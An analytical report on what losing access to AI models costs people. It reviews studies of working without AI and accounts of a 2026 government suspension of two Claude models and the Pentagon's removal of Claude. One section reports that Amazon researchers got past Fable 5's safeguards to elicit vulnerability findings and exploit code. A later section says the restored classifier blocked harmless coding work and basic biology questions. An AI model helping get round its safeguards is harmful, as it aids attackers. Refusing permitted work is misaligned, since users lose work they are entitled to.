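The diary study by Oh and colleagues describes how people cope without AI, which trading volumes and GitHub records do not show. Its ten South Korean participants wrote 200 entries over four working days, recording what they were doing whenever they felt the urge to use a model. Several compared being without AI to losing a household convenience, such as a dishwasher. One, an English teacher, took so much longer to prepare materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

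Having to drop some tasks made people decide which ones mattered, and some realised that they had been delegating core parts of their profession. The rougher writing they accepted was not always a real loss. One graduate student stopped polishing her English in messages to her professor, which probably did her very little harm. If people drop the least valuable work first, counting abandoned tasks will overstate their loss over a few days.

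The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of losing AI from those of keeping a diary about it. The participants also worked among people who still had the technology, and one said that someone who didn't use language models was "the only one losing out". The same participant thought that people would have discussed things with one another more if the study had lasted a year. Four days is enough time for people to get irritated and improvise, but not for an office to reorganise how it works.

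*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 61 students in China that tested whether the benefits of AI last after it is withdrawn. The students did two creative tasks a day for a week. In one, they had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, and in the other they proposed new features for a product. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days, and a randomly chosen half used it on the five days between.

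On the sixth day, the students with ChatGPT scored about 40 for the novelty of the unusual uses they came up with, against 15 for the other students. The next day, without ChatGPT, they scored 18 against 13, a difference just short of statistical significance. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its starting level, and found much the same in a follow-up after 30 days. But two of their tests suggest a small lasting benefit. The former ChatGPT users' product ideas were rated significantly more useful on day 7, and their unusual uses significantly more novel on day 30. With so many tests, one or two could reach significance by chance.

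When the students lost ChatGPT, a large benefit disappeared overnight, but they were no worse at these tasks than those who had never had it. A month later their ideas were still more alike than the other group's, scoring 0.39 against 0.33 on a similarity measure where identical answers score 1. They had used ChatGPT for only five days, far less use than most people have now had, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has used AI every day for three years.

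### Whether people lose the ability to manage without AI

The substitute in the formula for the net cost of withdrawal is often the person's own unaided work. If using AI has made someone worse at that work, the substitute is worth less, and the net cost of withdrawal is higher than the cost of never having had AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics in class, then took an exam without books or AI. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students who had only their books and notes, but 17% worse in the exam. Students whose chatbot gave hints written with teachers instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the book group in the exam.

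The 17% reflects a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill. The students were learning the material for the first time, and many missed the practice because they asked the chatbot for the answer. They also took the exam in the same session, so they had no time to catch up. Similarly, people who learned a job alongside AI may not know how to do it if they lose access.

Doctors who already had the skill offer a better test of whether it fades. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on screen. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4%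 of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully when it was off. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI beforehand, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier and may have been more tired. The patients may also have differed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is below their rate before AI arrived. AI would not normally make detection worse while it was running, so part of the fall probably had another cause.

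The most recent experiment found that students did better, not worse, on tests without AI if they had earlier been allowed to use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed or forbade AI. On a test without AI afterward, the students who had been allowed it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On another test without AI about a week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher, against the others' 50.0%, and they wrote better essays.

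How the students used AI seems to have mattered. From the chat records, Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and their advantage in essay quality had disappeared a week later. That group was only about seven people, if half the students had access and about 70% of those used it. The students also chose how to use AI, so those who had it do the work may already have been less interested in learning.

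Studies of working adults are just as divided. In work that Contractor and Reyes review, developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming tool scored substantially worse when tested without AI. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the drafts.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer had introduced AI software that suggested replies. They resolved 15% more problems an hour with it. During outages, they still worked faster than they had before the software arrived, especially those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. They had apparently learned from the suggestions. This makes it less likely that using AI at work always leaves people less capable without it.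 But the support workers still wrote and sent every reply, so the result may not extend to people who do less of the work themselves, as some who supervise coding agents may.

| | People | Exposure to AI | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 school students | Four class sessions | 17% worse in exams with an ordinary chatbot, no clear harm with a hint-giving one |
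| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | Up to three months | Detection down from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 61 students | Five days | About the same as without prior use |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | 3.9 points higher a week later |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | Weeks to months | Faster than before AI |

People seem to lose skills, or fail to gain them, mainly when AI does the part of the task that would have given them practice, so how they use AI probably matters more than how much they use it.

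### What people would accept to give up AI

The studies so far measure one activity at a time, but economists have also tried to put a single price on losing AI by asking people how much money they would accept to go without it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson described this method in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025. They offered a sample of Americans a choice between keeping generative AI for the next month and giving it up for a payment that varied from person to person. The researchers can work out what access is worth to the average user from the share of people who accept each amount.

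The average was $98 a month. The researchers multiplied this by an estimated 82 million American adult users and by 12 months:

$98 × 82 million × 12 ≈ $96 billion a year

The reported total of $97 billion, presumably calculated from unrounded figures, is what users gained in 2024 beyond what they paid. It was many times the revenue that AI companies earned from American consumers. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a newer estimate of $172 billion a year by early 2026 and reports that the value to the median user had tripled in a year.

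By the 2024 figures, a month without any generative AI would have cost American users about $8 billion (82 million × $98). The newer total implies about $14 billion. Neither figure is an estimate of the cost of withdrawing one model. Suppose a company withdrew a model that all 82 million people used, and each could switch to another worth 90% as much to them. Together they would lose about $0.8 billion over the month, plus the effort of switching. This is an illustration, since no survey has asked enough people how much money they would accept to give up one model while keeping the others.

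Surveys like this also measure group effects poorly. A student might demand $98 to give up AI because classmates would still have it. If the whole class lost it, the student would worry less about falling behind and might miss it less. The Korean participant who talked about losing out described this kind of value. A withdrawal that affects everyone could therefore cost less than the sum of individual answers. It could also cost more, because someone who loses AI alone can get help from colleagues who still have it, and because the surveys leave out what firms would lose.

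People also tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. In the undergraduate experiment, students who had not been allowed AI overestimated how much it would have raised their scores, while the diary participants had often underestimated how much time it saved them. METR's evidence comes from choices about real money instead of people's estimates. Some developers would not do half of their chosen tasks without AI for $50 an hour, although some of them may simply have had better-paid work.

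### How well the older results describe dependence now

The studies of 2023 and 2024 probably understate what people would lose today. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and most people had built little around it. They asked it questions, so when it disappeared they could look up the answers elsewhere. Losing an agent that has written most of a program is harder to recover from, because the developer has to understand the code before continuing it. Developers in METR's study also reported doing different kinds of work with agents, and often worked on something else while an agent ran. A developer who has planned a week around several agents working at once can't do all of that work alone in the same time.

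In 2023 the main alternatives to ChatGPT were weeks old, but someone who loses access to one model now can usually choose from several other good ones. These substitutes help most when only one company's models disappear. If more people depend on AI and more substitutes are available, the average loss from withdrawing one model may have changed little, while the loss from withdrawing many at once has grown a great deal.

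The evidence on skills may overstate lasting harm, because the researchers tested people soon after they lost the AI. Bastani's students had no chance to study the material again, and the Polish study did not measure whether detection rates recovered after doctors had worked without AI for some months. Relearning something is usually faster than learning it the first time. A doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies could plausibly recover within weeks, although patients examined in those weeks would be more likely to have a growth missed.

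Recovery is less certain for people who never had the skill. One of the Korean participants, a junior developer, described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Someone like that needs training rather than practice, and training takes months or years. A firm could find out how many of its staff are in this position by occasionally having them do some tasks without AI, which would also keep the others in practice.

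## The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for users in every country, including the US, because of an order from the US government. It had released the models three days earlier, and it restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By contrast, when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the service kept running everywhere else. The 2026 suspension is the nearest thing yet to an emergency withdrawal of a leading model on safety grounds. It did little visible damage, largely because hardly anyone had had time to build on the models.

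### From launch to order

Anthropic had been cautious with this line of models. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, only to selected organisations that could use it to protect their own systems. The programme, Project Glasswing, had about 200 members, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

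On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 was the same model made available to everyone, with classifiers that blocked requests resembling hacking. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described Fable 5 as the company's first wide release at this level of power. It cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic included it in paid plans until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits.

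The events that led to the suspension began at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department.

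The letter relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had ever enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

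| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Glasswing partners only |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for approved American organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts controls | Government lifts controls |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, with cloud resellers to follow | Restored, with talks continuing about wider partner access |

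### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government did not publish its evidence. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, gave the fullest account of its reasoning that month. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

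In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it.

Officials had reason to worry even if this bypass was minor. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. If one team had found a gap within three days, another might soon find a more serious one. The warning also came from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success, which made it harder to dismiss as a rival's complaint.

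Anthropic answered that the gap was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, distinguished bypasses that elicit some information in specific circumstances from universal ones that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal one. The company doubted that any developer could build safeguards without narrow gaps, and argued that requiring a recall over one such gap would halt every new release in the industry.

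Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested the technique, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake, but outside opinion mostly supported it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and did not think the findings were unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, described the prompts as designed for defensive work. The bypass itself therefore probably added little danger, though the order could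 still have been a reasonable precaution against undiscovered bypasses.

Applying the order to only one company is harder to defend. If other public models could do the same things, a consistent policy would have covered all of them or none. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic.

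The legal basis was also uncertain. Fable 5's users receive its answers, not its weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had consistently held that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government might reply that a foreign laboratory could send the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The uncertainty did not delay the shutdown, because the licence requirement applied immediately and Anthropic obeyed it before anyone could test it in court.

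### How quickly Anthropic switched the models off

The programmer Simon Willison, who had criticised GPT-4o's sudden removal, wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. In his published log (Willison, 2026), the model replied as usual shortly before 9:58 p.m. A minute later, the API returned a 404 error advising customers to use Opus 4.8.

That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, and almost nine hours after the call demanding removal within 90 minutes. Changing the system seems to have taken very little of this time, and the rest presumably went to reading the order, deciding how to comply and preparing the fallback. Willison's log covers only one account, so other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later.

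A few days into the suspension, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of the coding model GLM-5.2, so no order could have switched it off in the same way.

According to company instructions reproduced by 9to5Mac, new sessions in the Claude apps would open in the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error. API requests would fail, as they do after a retirement. People chatting with Claude therefore had a substitute in new sessions that evening, but an automated process could have stayed broken until Monday.

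### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Commerce restricted access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Billing addresses don't establish nationality, and a passport check alone would not have been enough because the legal definition of a foreign national excludes lawful permanent residents. API customers were even harder to screen, since an American firm may employ foreign engineers or pass the model's answers to users abroad. Anthropic had no list of people whose status it had confirmed, so it suspended access for everyone.

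Two weeks later the Commerce Department solved the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

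Mythos 5, the form with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared most about knowing who was using the model, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers and Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account. A provider that had already verified the hospitals, utilities and emergency services among its customers could keep the model available to them from the first day of a withdrawal while closing it to the public. Individuals and small firms would still lose access.

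The original order also cut off people who could have helped assess the danger. Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign researchers could deny access to some of the staff needed to fix the model. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, was evaluating both models when it lost access. An order written with more time might have exempted investigators from the start.

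### Who lost what

Developers lost any work Fable 5 had in progress when the suspension began, though nobody has counted the interrupted jobs. Anthropic promoted the model for tasks lasting several days, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, so a job started on Thursday could have been cut off on Friday night.

The best-documented individual claim comes from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) also quotes Legion's statement in the complaint that each day of the order disrupts its product and sidelines its engineers.

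Legion probably overstated some of this. A company asking for an urgent injunction generally has to show harm that money can't repair later, so its lawyers had an incentive to describe the loss that way. The Canadian engineers could still use Opus 4.8, and they had presumably been working with older models until 9 June. Legion also argued that it could never recover its lost competitive position, but competitors built on Claude lost Fable 5 the same evening, so it could have fallen behind only those using other companies' models.

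Most customers fell back to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much. Suppose a developer sends a model 2 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) in a day and receives 200,000 back. At Fable 5's prices of $10 and $50 per million, that costs:

2 × $10 + 0.2 × $50 = $30

The same work on Opus 4.8 costs $15. If Fable 5's better answers were worth $40 a day more to the developer's firm, the firm lost $25 a day after saving $15 on the model, or $300 over the 12 weekdays of the suspension. If they were worth less than $15 a day more, the firm was better off with Opus 4.8.

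Security teams probably lost more than anyone else. *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government on 14 June asking it to lift the ban. They argued that coders and defenders needed the best models to find and fix flaws. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that many organisations with Mythos were still experimenting with it, and that the suspension shortened the time they had before attackers learned to use equally strong models.

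Critics argued that ordinary models could do what the bypass allowed, and also that the suspension hurt defenders. Both claims can be true, because the bypass reached only routine abilities of Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked most security work, while Glasswing partners were using the far stronger abilities of Mythos 5. The loss to defenders was therefore concentrated in a couple of hundred organisations. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, and if that included Mythos Preview, these partners still had a fairly close substitute. Their loss would then consist of flaws found two or three weeks late, and none of them has published how many there were.

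Foreign institutions had less influence over the outcome than American ones. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended the offer within days. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than others to regain access because Anthropic restored its own platforms first.

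Anthropic apologised, but neither of its two main announcements mentions compensation for businesses. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that some subscribers could get a refund if they acted by 20 June, but warned that this conflicted with Anthropic's usual no-refund terms and advised readers to check with the company.

### What the usage data show

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That presumably counts everyone who could have selected the model, and the company did not say how many had. The most detailed public numbers come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compiled OpenRouter's weekly traffic.

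| Week | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | Z.ai's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | About 24 | 19.1% | About 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 June | About 29 | 20.7% | 5.95 | 0% |
| 16–22 June | About 32 | 17.7% | About 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | About 32 | 17.6% | 5.63 | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the timing does not fit this well. On the three days after the shutdown, traffic to Z.ai's existing model was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average of about 63 billion. It jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's price. A strong, cheap model would have won customers that week whether or not Fable 5 was available.

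Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by about 5% between launch week and the last week of June, but was still over 20% higher than in the week before the launch. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the final week instead of 5.6 trillion. Part of that gap likely comes from people who would have tried the new model once and gone back to a cheaper one. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, and its data exclude large firms that buy directly from Anthropic.

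Spending after Fable 5 returned also suggests that most paying customers did most of their work without it. In Ramp figures that Willison published, Opus 4.8 took 28% of July spending on Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 took 8.3%, and Fable 5 took less than either. Willison thinks Fable 5's price explains this, but the limits Anthropic placed on the restored model may also have contributed.

The research firm Forrester judged that the direct loss was small because Fable 5 had been available for only about 72 hours, too short a time for companies to integrate it deeply. Anthropic may have lost more through its competitors' progress. On 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the government's request, so it could not take full advantage of Fable 5's absence. But it released them widely in July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and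 Team Premium* put the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol close to Fable 5's at a third of the cost. Fable 5 had been the strongest model on general sale for three days before the suspension, and it kept that lead for only a few weeks after it returned.

Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that investors might now doubt whether the company could stay at the forefront if the government kept singling out its models. The cost of that doubt could exceed customers' combined losses, but Anthropic had no share price from which to measure it.

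### Why these losses are a low estimate

The suspension came with no notice, as an emergency withdrawal would, but was mild in almost every other way. Customers had used the models for only three days, so they still had their prompts, tests and code for Opus 4.8 and could often switch back by changing the model name. A firm that had spent a year adapting to Fable 5 would have had to migrate to a model it no longer knew.

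The fault was also in the safeguards around one model, and nobody suspected Opus 4.8. If investigators had traced a fault to how Anthropic trains its models, users might have lost Opus 4.8, the natural substitute, too.

Subscribers lost even less than the 19 days suggest. Their plans had included Fable 5 only until 22 June, so those who would not have paid extra after that lost ten days of access. Customers also expected the model back, since Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and promised to work for a quick return. The company could hardly have been so reassuring after a real incident with victims.

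Some of the harm from the suspension will never appear in traffic or spending figures. A firm is worse off if it now pays for a second supplier in case a government switches off the first, or if it avoids the newest models for their first few months. These precautions are not pure waste, because they would reduce the damage from any later withdrawal.

### How the two sides negotiated the return

Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to the company's own measurements, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

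Neither side published a formal agreement, so it is unclear which of Anthropic's promises were conditions and which it would have made anyway. The company promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release
- report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly
- set aside staff and computing for joint research
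- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this built on cooperation that had begun almost two years earlier. *Fable's Return and Fallout* treats the extra guardrails as part of the deal, and quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he credited the talks with "significant progress".

The government was also under pressure. Besides the security executives' letter and Legion's lawsuit, members of Congress questioned the novel use of export controls in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in American AI generally. The government nevertheless gained influence. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing models to officials before release, and Kessler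 told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau could restrict a model if they did not follow the scheme.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort a real attack would need, and how easily others could learn the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. Anthropic drew up the scale after the event and had an interest in that result, but an agreed scale would still have let officials on 12 June debate the bypass against shared criteria, as well as whom to believe. The scale would measure only danger, not what users would lose if the model were withdrawn.

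### What changed in the restored model

Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned on 1 July than before the suspension. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic sent to Opus 4.8 after notifying the user. Programmers whose work often triggered the classifier therefore regained only part of the access they had lost. Some users also complained that the model refused basic biology questions. Anthropic later loosened its biology safeguards and said it would keep refining the coding ones.

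Subscribers' terms also changed. Anthropic included Fable 5 in plans for the first seven days after its return, up to half of each plan's weekly limit. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* criticised this as less than the company had first offered. After more complaints, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), giving subscribers 12 days to replace the ten they had lost. It then kept Fable 5 in its more expensive plans at half the usual limits and gave Pro subscribers a single $100 credit. These limits came mainly from a shortage of computing capacity that Anthropic had expected before the order, so they are not really a result of the suspension.

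Mythos returned more slowly for organisations outside the United States. At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing access for its international Glasswing partners with the government. In September, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, then the current version, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic attributed the limit to the risk of misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so it might have kept the model from foreign partners even if Commerce had never sent its letter.

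## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, February to October 2026

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before the June suspension, whereas the American military had been approved to run Claude on classified networks since late 2024. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Claude. Civilian agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon had six months and took a little over seven, during a war in which it was using the model. Because the order covered every Anthropic model, users had to move to a competitor, as they would if all of one company's models shared a safety fault.

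### The dispute and the order

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Anthropic refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon said it planned neither use, but it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, feared that a model might stop working in the middle of a mission. Anthropic replied that its models were not yet safe enough for the two uses it prohibited, and that its limits did not affect operational decisions.

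Michael traces the break to January, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir, the defence software company that hosts Claude on secure military networks, whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael says the department's leaders then realised they depended on one provider and had no alternative (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

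On 27 February, a day before the war with Iran began, Trump told every agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "a seamless transition" (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). He also announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March.

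Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the letter was narrower. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

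### How Claude became hard to remove

Claude was the first AI model approved for classified networks, and until early 2026 the military had no comparable model on them. One reason, according to a defence official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), was that Claude was the easiest of the leading models to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud service. Google ran its models on its own cloud, and OpenAI mainly used Microsoft's. Michael added that Anthropic's rivals had made less effort to place their own engineers with customers.

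Palantir had also put Claude inside the Maven Smart System, its software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. McNamee, summarising reporting by the *Washington Post*, describes Maven as drawing on a vast amount of classified data to identify and rank targets in Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Her description is more modest, but both could be accurate, since a model can sort the evidence for a strike without being able to launch one.

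Kahn's description may still understate the dependence. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Air Force Times on 19 March, that Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows. Other staff had created agents to sift large amounts of data. Removing the model therefore affected work people had done with it as well as the answers it gave.

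The Pentagon did not have a full list of these uses. In late February it was reportedly asking its commands how much they relied on Claude, and it later told contractors to assess their own reliance. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), the law firm Taft advised contractors to look for Claude in software they had bought from others as well as in their own subscriptions. Contractors also had to check whether their contracts now required them to certify that they did not use it. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single model supplier.

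### Why changing the model was the easy part

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir called it simple. Adapting workflows to the new model is harder. For example, an intelligence analyst might have a workflow that reads the night's reports, picks out every mention of a convoy and marks each one on a map. Its prompt may no longer work well with the new model. When the Pentagon tested replacements, it found that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that varying the prompts improved the results.

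People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that operators would also have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and reconsider how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely too. Someone then has to check that the new model does what the military expects, which in the analyst's case means confirming that no convoys are missing from the map. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, according to one of Reuters' sources.

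A replacement then needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Most of this delay has little to do with which AI model is better. A commercial firm could start using a good substitute the week it found one.

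The military can shorten that wait by approving a second model before it needs one. In February it had not approved any other model comparable to Claude. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the order, but they were not ready to use there. Heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that officials were still working to integrate other models, with OpenAI's arriving through Amazon's cloud.

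Users also had to change their habits. People who have worked with Claude for months know which prompts go wrong and which answers need a second look. Kahn worried that at first they would check for Claude's usual mistakes while the new model made different ones. A workflow may therefore be less reliable for a while even if it seems to have moved successfully and the new model makes no more errors overall. This matters much more when analysts are helping to choose targets than when they are summarising a meeting.

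### Users who waited for Claude to come back

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still building workflows with it. Other staff were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. An IT contractor said that career technical staff hated the decision because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. One official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over the issue.

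This was partly loyalty to a product, but waiting could also be sensible. Suppose a team needs 400 hours to rebuild its workflows properly, or 560 hours if it leaves the job until the last few weeks. Starting at once costs 400 hours whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the government lifts the ban and 560 hours if it doesn't. If the chance of a reversal is *p*, the average cost of waiting is:

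(1 − *p*) × 560 hours

This is less than 400 hours whenever *p* is above about 29%. In March, many people could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 26 March that some federal leaders privately wanted Anthropic back for warfighting and cyber defence, and that sources on both sides thought a deal was possible. A federal judge paused the president's order the same day.

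The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would delay its phase-out in the hope of an agreement before the deadline. Contractors also had to choose between moving quickly to a new supplier and removing Claude in a way that made it easy to restore. A court challenge makes it hard for officials to get a model removed quickly, because it is hard to persuade users that the model isn't coming back.

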